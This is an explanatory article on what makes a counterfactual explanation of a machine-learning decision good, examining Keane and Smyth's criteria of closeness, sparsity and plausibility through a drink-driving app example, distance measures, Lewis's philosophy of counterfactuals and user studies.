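# What makes a counterfactual explanation good: Keane and colleagues on closeness, sparsity and plausibility

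## Counterfactual explanations and why one must be chosen among many

A counterfactual explanation tells someone how the input to a machine-learning model would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. For example, an applicant whose loan was rejected by a bank's software might learn that a higher income would have led to approval. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, a branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Counterfactual explanations are easy to produce. Almost any decision has a great many true ones, but most are of little use to the person receiving them, so anyone offering one needs some account of which are good.

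Mark Keane, Barry Smyth and their colleagues at University College Dublin have given one of the more definite accounts. Keane has held the chair of computer science there since 1998, but his doctorate is in cognitive psychology, according to *Bio Mark Keane* from the Insight Centre, an Irish data-analytics institute where Smyth also works. The group designs algorithms that generate counterfactuals, and has pointed out that the usual reasons for preferring one counterfactual to another are claims about human psychology that hardly anyone had tested on people.

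Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, imagine a phone app that predicts whether someone at a party is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app runs a classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones into a fixed set of classes, here "over the limit" and "under the limit". The classifier takes in five facts, or features, about each person: weight, time since drinking began, gender, whether the stomach is empty or full, and units of alcohol drunk. The case whose prediction needs explaining is called the query. In this example, the query is an 80 kg man who has drunk six units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit.

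Each possible combination of feature values is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier assigns a class to each point, and the decision boundary is the surface where the class changes. For the classifier f and the query x, f(x) = over. Any point x′ for which f(x′) = under is a counterfactual, and showing x′ to the drinker to explain the prediction is a counterfactual explanation.

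### What the statement claims

Keane and Smyth take their definition of a counterfactual explanation from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Each explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables V had the values v1, v2 and so on, and that it would have returned p′ if V had instead had the values v1′, v2′ and so on, with everything else unchanged. In the paper's loan example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

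The loan statement is only about the model. According to Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual of this form describes what some subject believes and what that belief depends on, and the belief need not reflect reality. If somebody trusts a person more for being a Capricorn, it is true that they would trust the person less under another star sign, but we learn nothing about Capricorns from this. Likewise, one can verify the loan statement by feeding the altered application into the model and reading the result. Predicting what would happen if the applicant actually got a better-paid job takes causal knowledge that the model does not normally contain.

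The clause "with all the rest unchanged" shows most clearly how the two questions differ. The condition is easy to meet inside the model, where one leaves the other values alone, but it often fails in life. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a lender whose model looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who follows the advice to earn more by changing jobs resets their length of employment to zero, and may be refused again. An applicant who stays put and waits for a raise gains on both features, so they need a smaller raise than the explanation suggested. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactual explanations show people where they need to get to, but not how to get there.

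Sometimes a person can make the recommended change and gain nothing of value. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, consider a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, partly from their symptoms. The counterfactual may well be that the hospital would have let a visitor in if they had no cough. Taking cough drops will then change the prediction without treating the infection.

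People do seem to confuse what would change an AI system's prediction with what would change the real outcome. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) told 93 participants about Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary, and asked them about nine factors, ranging from an advanced degree to an office plant. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group learned this too and also saw a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants who saw the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom change the factor (p < .001 against each of the other groups). Yet they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than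 the prediction-only group did, so the shift was apparently in their causal beliefs. The effect was fairly small (η² = .03, or about 3 per cent of the variation in answers), but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 participants. In that experiment, a note explaining that the system learns correlations, which may not be causes, reduced the recommendations to roughly the level of the prediction-only group.

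It is less certain how much of this is due to the counterfactual wording, because no group received the same information in another form, such as a plain list of the factors that raise the system's prediction. Such a list might have misled people just as badly.

### Explaining with cases

Keane and Smyth come to the subject from case-based reasoning, an AI method that handles a new problem, the query, by retrieving a similar past case and reusing or adapting its solution. Such a system can explain its decision by showing the past case. Traditionally this was a factual case, which resembles the query and has the same outcome. For example, a bank might explain a loan refusal by showing that it also refused an earlier customer who had the same salary and wanted the same amount. A counterfactual case resembles the query but has a different outcome. In the loan example, it shows the customer that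 the bank would have agreed to a slightly smaller amount. The query's nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar real case in the data that belongs to another class.

Keane and Smyth hold that, intuitively, the counterfactual case explains more, and a simple argument supports this. If the app tells the drinker that someone with a similar profile was also over the limit, the prediction could still have depended on his weight, his empty stomach, the six units or anything else the two people share. A case that matches him in all but one feature and falls in the other class shows that this feature can make the difference. This argument assumes that the counterfactual case is very like the query, but the nearest unlike neighbour may be too different to isolate any one feature.

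### Why researchers took them up

Counterfactuals appealed partly for psychological reasons. Tim Miller's review of the social science of explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), highlighted the finding that why-questions are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than some alternative, which philosophers call the foil. A related paper by Miller and colleagues, *Explainable AI* (2017), adds that such questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. For a refused applicant, the foil is approval, and a counterfactual gives a difference that would have led to it. The psychologist Ruth Byrne connected the AI work with research on how people reason about what might have been, but warned in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial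 Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that some counterfactuals help people understand more than others.

This support is less direct than it may look, because evidence that people ask contrastive questions does not yet show that they want a minimally altered input as the answer. A contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes, whereas a counterfactual one shows which small changes to the input would lead to another outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that researchers often conflate the two, and that the distinction is less clear when there are only two classes, as with loans and breathalysers.

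Counterfactual explanations also had a practical motive. It may be impossible to convey the inner workings of a large neural network to a layperson; even the toy network that Wachter and colleagues used to predict law students' grades from three features had 941 weights. Producing a counterfactual requires only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) observes that a counterfactual is also bound to be true of the model because it rests on the model's actual predictions, while some rival methods explain a simplified approximation. Barocas and colleagues note that a firm can give such explanations without disclosing its model, and so keep its trade secrets.

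The legal motive for offering counterfactuals has changed since 2017. Wachter and colleagues argued then that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation of individual decisions, and that counterfactuals would meet and even exceed what it did require. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on a case in which a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, and that it could be appropriate to say how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which is nearly a description of a counterfactual (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). But it also held that the person must be able to understand which data went into the decision and how they were used. A single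 counterfactual would seem to fall short of that, because it mentions only the features it changes.

### The drinker's two counterfactuals

None of these motives settles which counterfactual to give. Keane and Smyth set two of them beside the query:

| Feature | Query | "Good" counterfactual | "Bad" counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Duration | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
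| Gender | Male | Male | Female |
| Stomach | Empty | Empty | Full |
| Units | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Class | Over | Under | Under |

Both alternatives are under the limit, so both satisfy the definition. The good one changes only the duration, which places the decision boundary for a drinker like this one between an hour and an hour and a half. The bad one changes four features, and the drinker cannot tell from it whether the extra two hours, the meal or the gender made the difference. The fourth change, an additional half unit, presumably made a result under the limit less likely. He also cannot do much with this explanation, because at the end of a party he cannot change his gender or go back and eat dinner before drinking.

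Keane and Smyth read the good counterfactual as advice that if you stop drinking for thirty minutes, you could be under the limit. This advice goes beyond the model, because it relies on the drinker's knowledge that the body clears alcohol over time. That makes it reasonable, but it might still fail, because blood alcohol can keep rising for a while after the last drink. The example is good for showing what a clear explanation looks like, but less good for showing that clear explanations are safe to act on.

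### Prolixity

If an hour and a half is enough to bring the man under the limit, then on any sensible classifier so is an hour and forty minutes or two hours, and each of these can be combined with a meal or slightly fewer units. Keane and Smyth call this abundance of counterfactuals "prolixity". In their loan version, an applicant could receive a separate counterfactual for every $10 step in salary, which would not be helpful.

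The standard way to choose among counterfactuals is to pick the smallest change that flips the prediction. However, there is no single way to compare the size of a change in euros with one in years or in gender, and methods differ in how they do it. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods generate significantly different counterfactuals.

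Choosing one counterfactual over another can conceal what influences a decision. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a lender's model refuses a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and makes her a man. Another raises it to €26,000, gives her a permanent job and makes her a year older. A lender that minimises the number of changed features would report the first, which changes two features rather than three. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can instead adopt a standard distance measure, under which the second is slightly closer to the original application (1.025 against 1.044). Both counterfactuals are true of the model, but only the first reveals that the applicant's gender can affect the outcome.

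A lender that offers an applicant several counterfactuals still has to choose which three or four of the thousands to offer. Wachter and colleagues sensibly recommend offering several in many situations, because a single one may point to something the person cannot change. But Barocas and colleagues point out that a firm that gives out more and more of them will eventually reveal the model it wanted to protect.

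Choosing among counterfactuals requires criteria, and the literature has largely converged on three. Closeness, or proximity, means that the total change from query to counterfactual is small under a chosen distance measure. Sparsity means that few features differ, and Keane and Smyth allow a good counterfactual no more than two. Plausibility means that the counterfactual describes a case that could exist and that people would accept. A loan explanation in which a clerk would have to earn $1 million fails this criterion. Keane and Smyth considered plausibility the least solved problem of the three.

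## Closeness: how far the counterfactual is from the case explained

Of the three criteria, closeness is the easiest to give to a computer, because it comes down to a single number. Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the query, x′ is a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate, such as a probability, and y′ is the target score. The first term is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows as the gap between them widens. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance from the query to the candidate. The weight λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much missing the target counts relative to distance. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again, until the score is close enough to the target. Once λ is very large, missing the target outweighs almost any distance, so the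 search returns roughly the nearest input with the target score.

Wachter and colleagues tested this method on a network that estimates women's risk of diabetes from eight measurements, to find what would have given each woman a risk score of 0.5. For one woman, it was an insulin level of 154.3, which gave a score of 0.51. The method always puts the counterfactual next to the decision boundary, because going further would add distance without any benefit. This helps explain the decision by showing where the boundary is, but it leaves no margin for error for anyone who treats the counterfactual as advice.

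The search also works best when f has a slope to follow. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) point out in *NICE* that many of the best models for tabular data are collections of decision trees, which have no slope, and that the search is slow on them.

### Measuring the distance

The distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest as a first choice is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature k, one takes the difference between query and candidate, ignores its sign, divides it by MADₖ and adds the results. MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which is the median of the cases' distances from the feature's median. Suppose five people at the party have been drinking for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours. The median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, and their median is 1, so the MAD is one hour. The standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, is over three hours,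 mostly because of the person who has been drinking for ten. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly because outliers have little effect on it.

Without the division, the distance would depend on the units. Half an hour would count as 0.5 if recorded in hours but 30 if recorded in minutes. The division also lets a feature that varies widely across the data change more while adding the same amount to the distance.

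Adding up absolute differences gives what mathematicians call the L1 or Manhattan distance. The main alternative is L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Wachter and colleagues compared the two on their law-school network, whose three features are race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. These are the results for two students, one with a prediction below average and one above:

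| | Student below average | Student above average |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3 | GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0 |
| L2, unscaled | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9 |
| L2, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1 | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9 | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4 |

GPA has a much narrower range than the exam score, but without scaling, a one-point change in either adds the same amount to the distance. The search therefore mostly changes GPA and produces impossible values such as −1.6. Wachter and colleagues also had to restrict race to its two recorded codes, 0 and 1, because the search had returned fractions and negative numbers for it. After that, all three distances gave counterfactuals in which the Black students in the sample became white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

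Minimizing the scaled L1 distance leaves GPA unchanged. To see why, suppose that one step in feature A raises a score by 1, one step in feature B raises it by 0.8, and the query's score must rise by 1. Under L1, the closest solution is one full step in A, at a distance of 1, and any mixture of A and B is farther away. Under L2, the closest solution is 0.61 of a step in A and 0.49 in B, at a straight-line distance of only 0.78. L2 therefore spreads the change over many features, while L1 tends to concentrate it where it has the most effect.

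The formula needs an addition before it can handle the drinker. Gender and stomach are categories, and if we code them as 0 and 1, the MAD is zero whenever more than half the people share a value, so we would be dividing by zero. One solution is to count each mismatch as 1. Let us also say, with invented figures, that the MAD is one hour for duration and two units for alcohol. The good counterfactual changes only the duration, by half an hour, so its distance is 0.5/1 = 0.5. The bad one changes the duration by two hours, the alcohol by half a unit, and both categories:

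2/1 + 0.5/2 + 1 + 1 = 4.25

L2 gives 0.5 and 2.46, so the two distances agree about which is closer.

But if a mismatch counts as 1, a change of gender counts as much as one hour of drinking. Scaling the differences in hours changes this. Brughmans and colleagues divide by the range, the gap between a feature's largest and smallest values. Among the five people at the party, a change of gender would then count as much as nine hours. They note that the What-If Tool, an interactive program for finding counterfactuals, divides by the standard deviation instead, which would make it count as much as about three hours.

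### From nearby inputs to nearby worlds

Wachter and colleagues describe the nearest input that changes the decision as the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different. The phrase recalls the philosopher David Lewis, and it suggests an argument for preferring close counterfactuals:

1. We judge a counterfactual statement by what happens in the closest possible world where its if-clause is true.
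2. The distance between two inputs measures how close two worlds are.
3. So the nearest input that changes the decision gives the best explanation.

Much of the appeal of closeness seems to come from reasoning of this kind, though Wachter and colleagues do not make the argument this way. They say their method is more like the computer scientist Judea Pearl's, which intervenes on variables, than like Lewis's, and they leave open which distance is best.

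The first premise has wide support. Lewis began his 1973 book *Counterfactuals* with the claim that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. Arregui (2025) recounts in *Counterfactuals* that Lewis took this to mean that kangaroos topple over in any possible world where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as their having no tails permits. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and we ignore those where gravity is also weaker. Even Hájek, who attacks accounts based on similarity, says in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that philosophers agree on them to an unusual extent.

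However, this premise is about when a counterfactual is true, and the conclusion is about which one explains best. Both of the drinker's counterfactuals are true of the app, even though the bad one is further away. The argument needs another premise, about what helps people understand a decision, and Lewis's theory does not contain one.

The search also runs in the opposite direction from Lewis's analysis, since it starts from the desired outcome and looks for inputs that would have gone with it, whereas Lewis starts from an if-clause and asks what would follow. The search is like reasoning that if the app had put the man under the limit, he would have to have been drinking for longer. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis calls such reasoning from a changed present to a changed past "back-tracking", and holds that we accept it only in special contexts.

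The second premise is harder to defend. In a 1973 paper reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis warns that differences between worlds "never come singly, but in infinite multitudes". If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions, the orders in his camp or the preparation of the boats would have had to differ as well. If we change one thing and hold everything else fixed, as a one-feature counterfactual does, we no longer have a possible world at all. Two nearby inputs therefore need not describe two nearby worlds.

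Lewis also doubted that the similarity of worlds could be measured in numbers. His theory needs only an ordering, and he granted that a counterfactual based on it "has no place in the language of the exact sciences". Sometimes there is no closest world. Suppose Lewis had been over seven feet tall. For any height above seven feet, there is another that is nearer to his actual height. Similarly, if a lender approves every income strictly above £30,000, there is no lowest income that qualifies, although a program can avoid this problem by rounding to the nearest pound. Ties are more awkward. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and Lewis thinks we can say only that it would have been one or the other. When two counterfactuals are equally close to a query, a program that reports just one makes an arbitrary choice.

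The most serious mismatch is in what counts as similar. Kit Fine objected that Lewis's theory makes the claim "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" false, because a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than one that ends in nuclear war. In his 1979 paper, Lewis replied that counterfactuals don't depend on the kind of similarity we would name offhand. His priorities were, in order, to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, to keep as much of history as possible exactly the same, and to avoid small violations. Approximate similarity in matters of fact came last and was "of little or no importance". A distance between inputs mostly measures this approximate similarity. For example, it treats an income of £45,000 as closer to £30,000 than £60,000 is.

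Kment offers counterexamples to these priorities in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* reports that Pollock preferred an account based on minimal change to one based on maximal similarity. This sounds more like what the algorithms do, though it would still need a way to measure change. Lewis thought that the right kind of similarity varied with context, so someone could adopt the scaled L1 distance as the right kind for talking about loan software. But he also held that we should find the right kind by starting from the counterfactuals we already accept, and a formula chosen because it is convenient to minimise has not been tested against those.

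### Close but unhelpful

Whether close counterfactuals explain best is therefore a question about people, and in 2021 Keane, Smyth and two colleagues argued that nobody had answered it. They knew of no study in which people's ratings showed that closer counterfactuals seem more plausible, though researchers have since begun to run such studies. It was also unclear how close a counterfactual has to be. Papers measured distance with L1, L2 and various mixtures, but no user study had shown which of these best matches the distance that people perceive. A program could therefore score well on closeness without anyone knowing whether its users would notice that closeness.

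They also argued that a very close counterfactual can be nonsense. A house with 2.312 rooms is very near a query house with two, but no such house exists. Rounding would fix that example but not another of theirs, which involves an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The nearest unlike neighbour, a real recording, was at an L1 distance of 38.29 from the query. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an artificial recording at a distance of only 3.88, but it contained a spike that made it unlike the model's training data. The Dublin group thought that neither recording would seem plausible to users, although this was their judgement and not a test result.

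The problem is worst with images. Researchers in computer security and vision study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies them. One method, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, which Wachter and colleagues acknowledge is "a counterfactual by a different name". People can barely see such changes. Suppose a network labels a photograph as a dog. The nearest counterfactual might be a photograph that looks identical to us but that the network labels as something else. This counterfactual is true and extremely close, but it doesn't tell us what in the original picture led the network to label it a dog.

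Wachter and colleagues give two answers. The first is that work on adversarial examples mostly uses distances that favour tiny changes to many pixels, whereas an explanation should change only a few variables. The second is that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so it matters at least as much that the counterfactual is a *possible* world as that it is a close one. This second answer means that closeness alone cannot pick out good explanations. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals will not reliably explain decisions about images until researchers can better describe what real images are like.

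The objection is weaker for tabular data, where the user can read every change. If a lender's model would have approved an applicant had they earned £3 more, the applicant can at least understand the explanation. It might also reveal an irregularity in the model that an auditor would want to know about. But the applicant might wrongly conclude that £3 generally makes a difference.

### The case for closeness

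A close counterfactual keeps more of the circumstances of the person who asked, so it can tell them more about their own result. This is the best reason to want one, and it does not depend on Lewis. If the man at the party hears about a woman who ate dinner and drank over three hours, he learns only that the app puts some people under the limit, which he presumably knew.

Closeness should also limit the change people are told they need to make. Brughmans and colleagues describe a 39-year-old with an income of $32,000 whose application would succeed at $40,000. It would also succeed at $60,000, but telling her that would make the increase she needs look three and a half times as large. This argument for closeness works only if distance tracks effort, and the MAD measures how much people differ from one another, not how hard it is to change. Ages vary widely, so a few years' difference in age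 is a small distance, but nobody can become younger, and becoming older takes everyone the same time.

Wachter and colleagues have another defence of this distance, which gets less attention. People sometimes want an explanation to check whether the lender has made a mistake in their data. Suppose that errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, so the probability of an error e is proportional to exp(−|e|/b), where b sets the typical size. Their joint probability is then proportional to exp(−Σₖ|eₖ|/bₖ), which is largest when the scaled L1 distance is smallest. The nearest counterfactual is therefore the most likely set of errors that would have changed the decision. This gives the distance a clear meaning, though strictly b should reflect how inaccurate the records are, while the MAD reflects how much applicants vary.

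Psychology offers some support too. The review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* describes a "nearest possible world" constraint on human thought. When people imagine how things might have gone, they make few changes to what happened, which is part of what separates counterfactual thinking from fantasy. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017), in *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, tested a related idea by asking 44 people to describe events from their own lives and, a week later, to imagine how each could have gone better or worse. The next day, participants rated how similar each imagined event was to the memory and how plausible it was. The two ratings correlated at about 0.42. Plausibility correlated more weakly with how easy the event was to imagine (0.15 for worse outcomes and 0.22 for better ones). De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021),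 in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, also found that perceived similarity predicted perceived plausibility, in seven studies with 6,405 participants.

Given these results, people will probably find a counterfactual more believable when it is more similar to what actually happened. But the participants judged similarity for themselves, and a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in plausibility unexplained. They also rated whether an event could have happened, not whether it explained a decision.

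There is also evidence that people judge similarity by whether a counterfactual preserves the likely causes of what happened, rather than by numerical distance. The scaled L1 distance ignores these causes. *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues, 2023) taught 207 people about an imaginary animal that eats between one and ten berries a day. On days when it has a certain enzyme in its blood, it eats either very little or a great deal. Participants then learned that it had eaten one berry, and judged how many it would have eaten if it had eaten more. If plausibility depended on simple distance, two berries would be the most plausible answer and ten the least. Instead, participants leaned towards both extremes, apparently because they inferred that the enzyme was present and kept it fixed when imagining alternatives. This pattern was weaker or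 absent when they had learned that the enzyme did not affect eating.

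## Sparsity: how many features change, and of what kind

The sparsity of a counterfactual depends on a simple count:

d₀(x, x′) = the number of features k for which xₖ ≠ x′ₖ

Mathematicians call this count L0 because it belongs to the same family as L1 and L2. Suppose we raise each absolute difference to a power p and add up the results. When p is 1, the sum is the L1 distance. As p shrinks towards 0, the result for every nonzero difference approaches 1, whatever its size, so the sum approaches the number of changed features. L0 therefore ignores the size of a change, and a counterfactual that changes only a clerk's salary is equally sparse whether it raises the salary by $1 or to $1 million.

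The drinker's case shows how sparsity and closeness can come apart. Let us keep the invented figures from before, a MAD of one hour for duration and two units for alcohol, and stipulate that the app puts all three of these alternatives under the limit:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Scaled L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units in 1 hour | 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 5.5 units in 1.25 hours | 2 | 0.5/2 + 0.25/1 = 0.5 |
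| 6 units in 1.5 hours | 1 | 0.5/1 = 0.5 |

Cutting the six units to four is sparser than making two small adjustments, but twice as far from the query. The last row is the "good" counterfactual from the party example. It is as far from the query as the two small adjustments, and its only advantage over them is that it changes fewer features.

Wachter and colleagues argued that their method gives sparse counterfactuals because L1 tends to concentrate the change in a few features. But Keane and Smyth point to tests in which many of the method's counterfactuals still changed more than four features. One likely reason is that features have limited ranges, so if the most effective feature can move only half as far as the decision requires, others have to change too.

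The number of changed features also depends on how large a difference must be to count. Under exact matching, men weighing 80 kg and 80.1 kg differ in weight, although nobody would mention that in an explanation. Keane and Smyth also tried treating values within 1 per cent of each other as equal. Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, ignored differences of up to a fifth of a standard deviation. For the five people at the party, whose drinking times have a standard deviation of over three hours, that is roughly 40 minutes. The good counterfactual, with its extra half hour, would then not differ from the query in any feature. The party data are tiny and contain an extreme value, but a tolerance wide enough to remove trivial differences can clearly also remove decisive ones.

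### Why fewer changes might be better

Researchers who give a reason for wanting few changes usually cite the limits of working memory, which holds the information we are using at a given moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items, and many later estimates are nearer four.

These figures don't give a maximum number of changed features without further assumptions. If a reader must remember both the actual and the altered value of each feature, two changes mean remembering four values and four changes mean eight, so a maximum of two or three changes looks about right. But someone reading a letter from a bank can look back at it, so they don't need to remember every value. People also group items together. Someone who learns that he would have been under the limit if he had stayed for three hours and eaten dinner may remember both changes as one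 longer evening.

Keane and Smyth prefer an explanation from category learning. They cite a 1987 paper by Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson as showing that people learning categories of unfamiliar items prefer the items to differ in a single feature, because this makes the categories easier to learn. For example, if two species of beetle differ only in their spots, a beginner knows what to look at, but if they also differ in their legs and antennae, the beginner has to work out which differences matter.

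This is the basis for Keane and Smyth's limit of two changed features, but the evidence does not quite support that number. A preference for one difference over several would support a limit of one, since two is already several, and they give no separate argument for allowing a second change. A limit of one would have been hard to apply, because pairs of real cases that differ in just one feature and fall in different classes were very rare in the datasets they examined.

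It is also unclear how much explaining a decision has in common with learning a category. The beginner with the beetles sees many examples and wants a rule for classifying the next one, while an applicant refused by a bank sees one counterfactual and mostly wants to understand that decision. The comparison fits better for someone who uses the breathalyser app every weekend and gradually learns how it works.

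Keane and Smyth also report that the preference for single differences may not hold when people know that the features depend on one another. This exception could cover many everyday cases. House buyers, for example, know that an extra bedroom usually comes with more floor space. A counterfactual that adds only the bedroom is sparser than one that changes both features, but it describes an odder house, and a buyer might well find the two-feature version easier to follow. Unlike beginners looking at unfamiliar beetles, loan applicants and drinkers know a good deal about how incomes, jobs, meals and evenings fit together.

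Another argument for sparsity doesn't depend on psychology. If a counterfactual makes only one change, that change must be what flips the decision, but if it makes several, a smaller set of them might have been enough. With n changes, there are 2ⁿ − 2 smaller combinations that include at least one change, so there are two when n is 2 and 14 when n is 4, as in the drinker's bad counterfactual.

But a program can run the model on all 14. If none of them flips the decision, every change is necessary, and the explanation can include that fact. In the drinker's case, at least the additional half unit is unnecessary. This suggests that including unnecessary changes harms an explanation more than including many changes. A counterfactual with two changes, one of them unnecessary, meets Keane and Smyth's definition but may mislead the reader about what affected the decision, while in a longer one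 with four necessary changes, every change clearly matters.

### Do people want only one change?

Most of the experiments that first showed counterfactuals to be useful explanations changed only one feature in each counterfactual, so they could not test how many features should change. Maximilian Förster, Mathias Klier and their colleagues at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests. Over several studies, they varied the median number of changed features in the explanations. When participants judged how concrete, relevant and coherent the explanations were, they did not favour the sparsest ones.

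The Dublin group's accounts of the result differ on how many feature changes people preferred. Its 2021 survey took the Ulm studies to show that people find two or three changes much better than one, and Warren, Smyth and Keane also give two or three. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, give three or four, although they cite one of the same Ulm papers as the survey. If people prefer two or three changes, Keane and Smyth's definition allows explanations with two but excludes those with three, and if people prefer three or four, it excludes everything they prefer.

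On either reading, the Ulm results count against the idea that fewer changes are always better, but the reason is less clear. A single change may seem to leave too much out, particularly when the reader suspects that the bank considered a dozen things. It may also seem incoherent, as with the house that gains a bedroom but no floor space. In a related 2021 study, the Ulm group found that people judged counterfactuals from its own model to be more realistic and typical than ones with values drawn at random from the training data. People apparently notice whether the values in a case fit together, and making them fit may take an extra change or two. The number of changes is also difficult to vary on its own, because each additional change brings in another feature, and participants may have liked that feature rather than the higher number.

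Findings on simplicity in other kinds of explanation are also mixed. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, reports two experiments, with 213 and 313 participants, in which people generally preferred simple explanations. But the preference depended on how probable the explanations were, how the experiment represented the subject matter, and whether people were explaining causes or effects. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, a thesis from Trinity College Dublin, found a strong preference for simple causal explanations. Participants chose them even over more complex ones that mentioned something a person could control, such as a treatable disease. Counterfactual explanations could weaken this preference, so a preference for simple causal explanations is poor evidence that people want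 counterfactuals to be as short as possible.

The Ulm participants gave their opinions of explanations, and those opinions may not match how well they understood the model. The Dublin experiments on feature types later showed that people can like an explanation without learning much from it.

### What counts as one feature

Few researchers say how many changes are acceptable, and those who do disagree widely. Keane and Smyth set a limit of two, while David Martens and Foster Provost, who explain how software classifies documents, accept 8 to 30. These limits conflict less than they seem to, because the features are so different. Each word in a document can be a feature, and a reader would take in twenty words about football as one topic, whereas twenty changes to a loan application would be separate facts about a person's life.

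The problem is worse for images. A photograph 200 pixels square has 40,000 pixels, but a person comparing two photographs does not see 40,000 features. Changing one pixel would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing, while giving a dog pointed ears might alter thousands of pixels and look like a single change. Researchers can instead count larger units, such as "superpixels" (patches of neighbouring pixels) or recurring shapes in a recording like an EEG. The count then depends on how they divide up the image or recording, so someone has to check that people divide it up in the same way.

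Even in a table of loan applicants, the number of features that change can depend on how the data are stored. Many programs use one-hot encoding, which stores a category as a set of columns containing 0 or 1. If occupation has one column for "nurse" and another for "clerk", changing an applicant's job from nurse to clerk alters two columns but only one fact. A program that counts columns would count two changes and, under a limit of two, allow no others.

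Correlated features raise the opposite problem. Salary before tax and salary after tax are two features in the data, but the person who earns the salary thinks of them as nearly one. A program that limits the number of changed features favors changing only one of them, which can produce a sparse counterfactual with an impossible tax bill. Counting groups of features that people think of together would better fit the evidence from category learning, because it would allow for the exception about prior knowledge. But someone would have to identify those groups in each domain.

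### Categories and quantities

Two counterfactuals that each change one feature can differ in how easy they are to understand. The drinker's gender and whether his stomach is full are categorical features, with a fixed set of possible values, whereas his weight and how long he drank are continuous. Psychologists have long known that people who imagine how an accident could have been avoided do not spontaneously alter continuous variables such as speed or time. Yet most programs that generate counterfactuals treat the two types alike.

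Warren and colleagues tested the distinction on 127 people with a simulated app called SafeLimit, which uses a standard formula to estimate blood alcohol from the same five features as the party example. In a training phase, participants saw the details of 40 people, one at a time, judged whether each was over or under the limit, and then saw the app's answer. For 41 participants, the answer came with a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit on three units instead of four. Another 43 received a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The remaining 43, the control group, learned only that John was over the limit. In the testing phase, all participants judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

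Every counterfactual changed exactly one feature, and each feature had eight items in each phase. The design therefore held sparsity constant while varying the type of feature.

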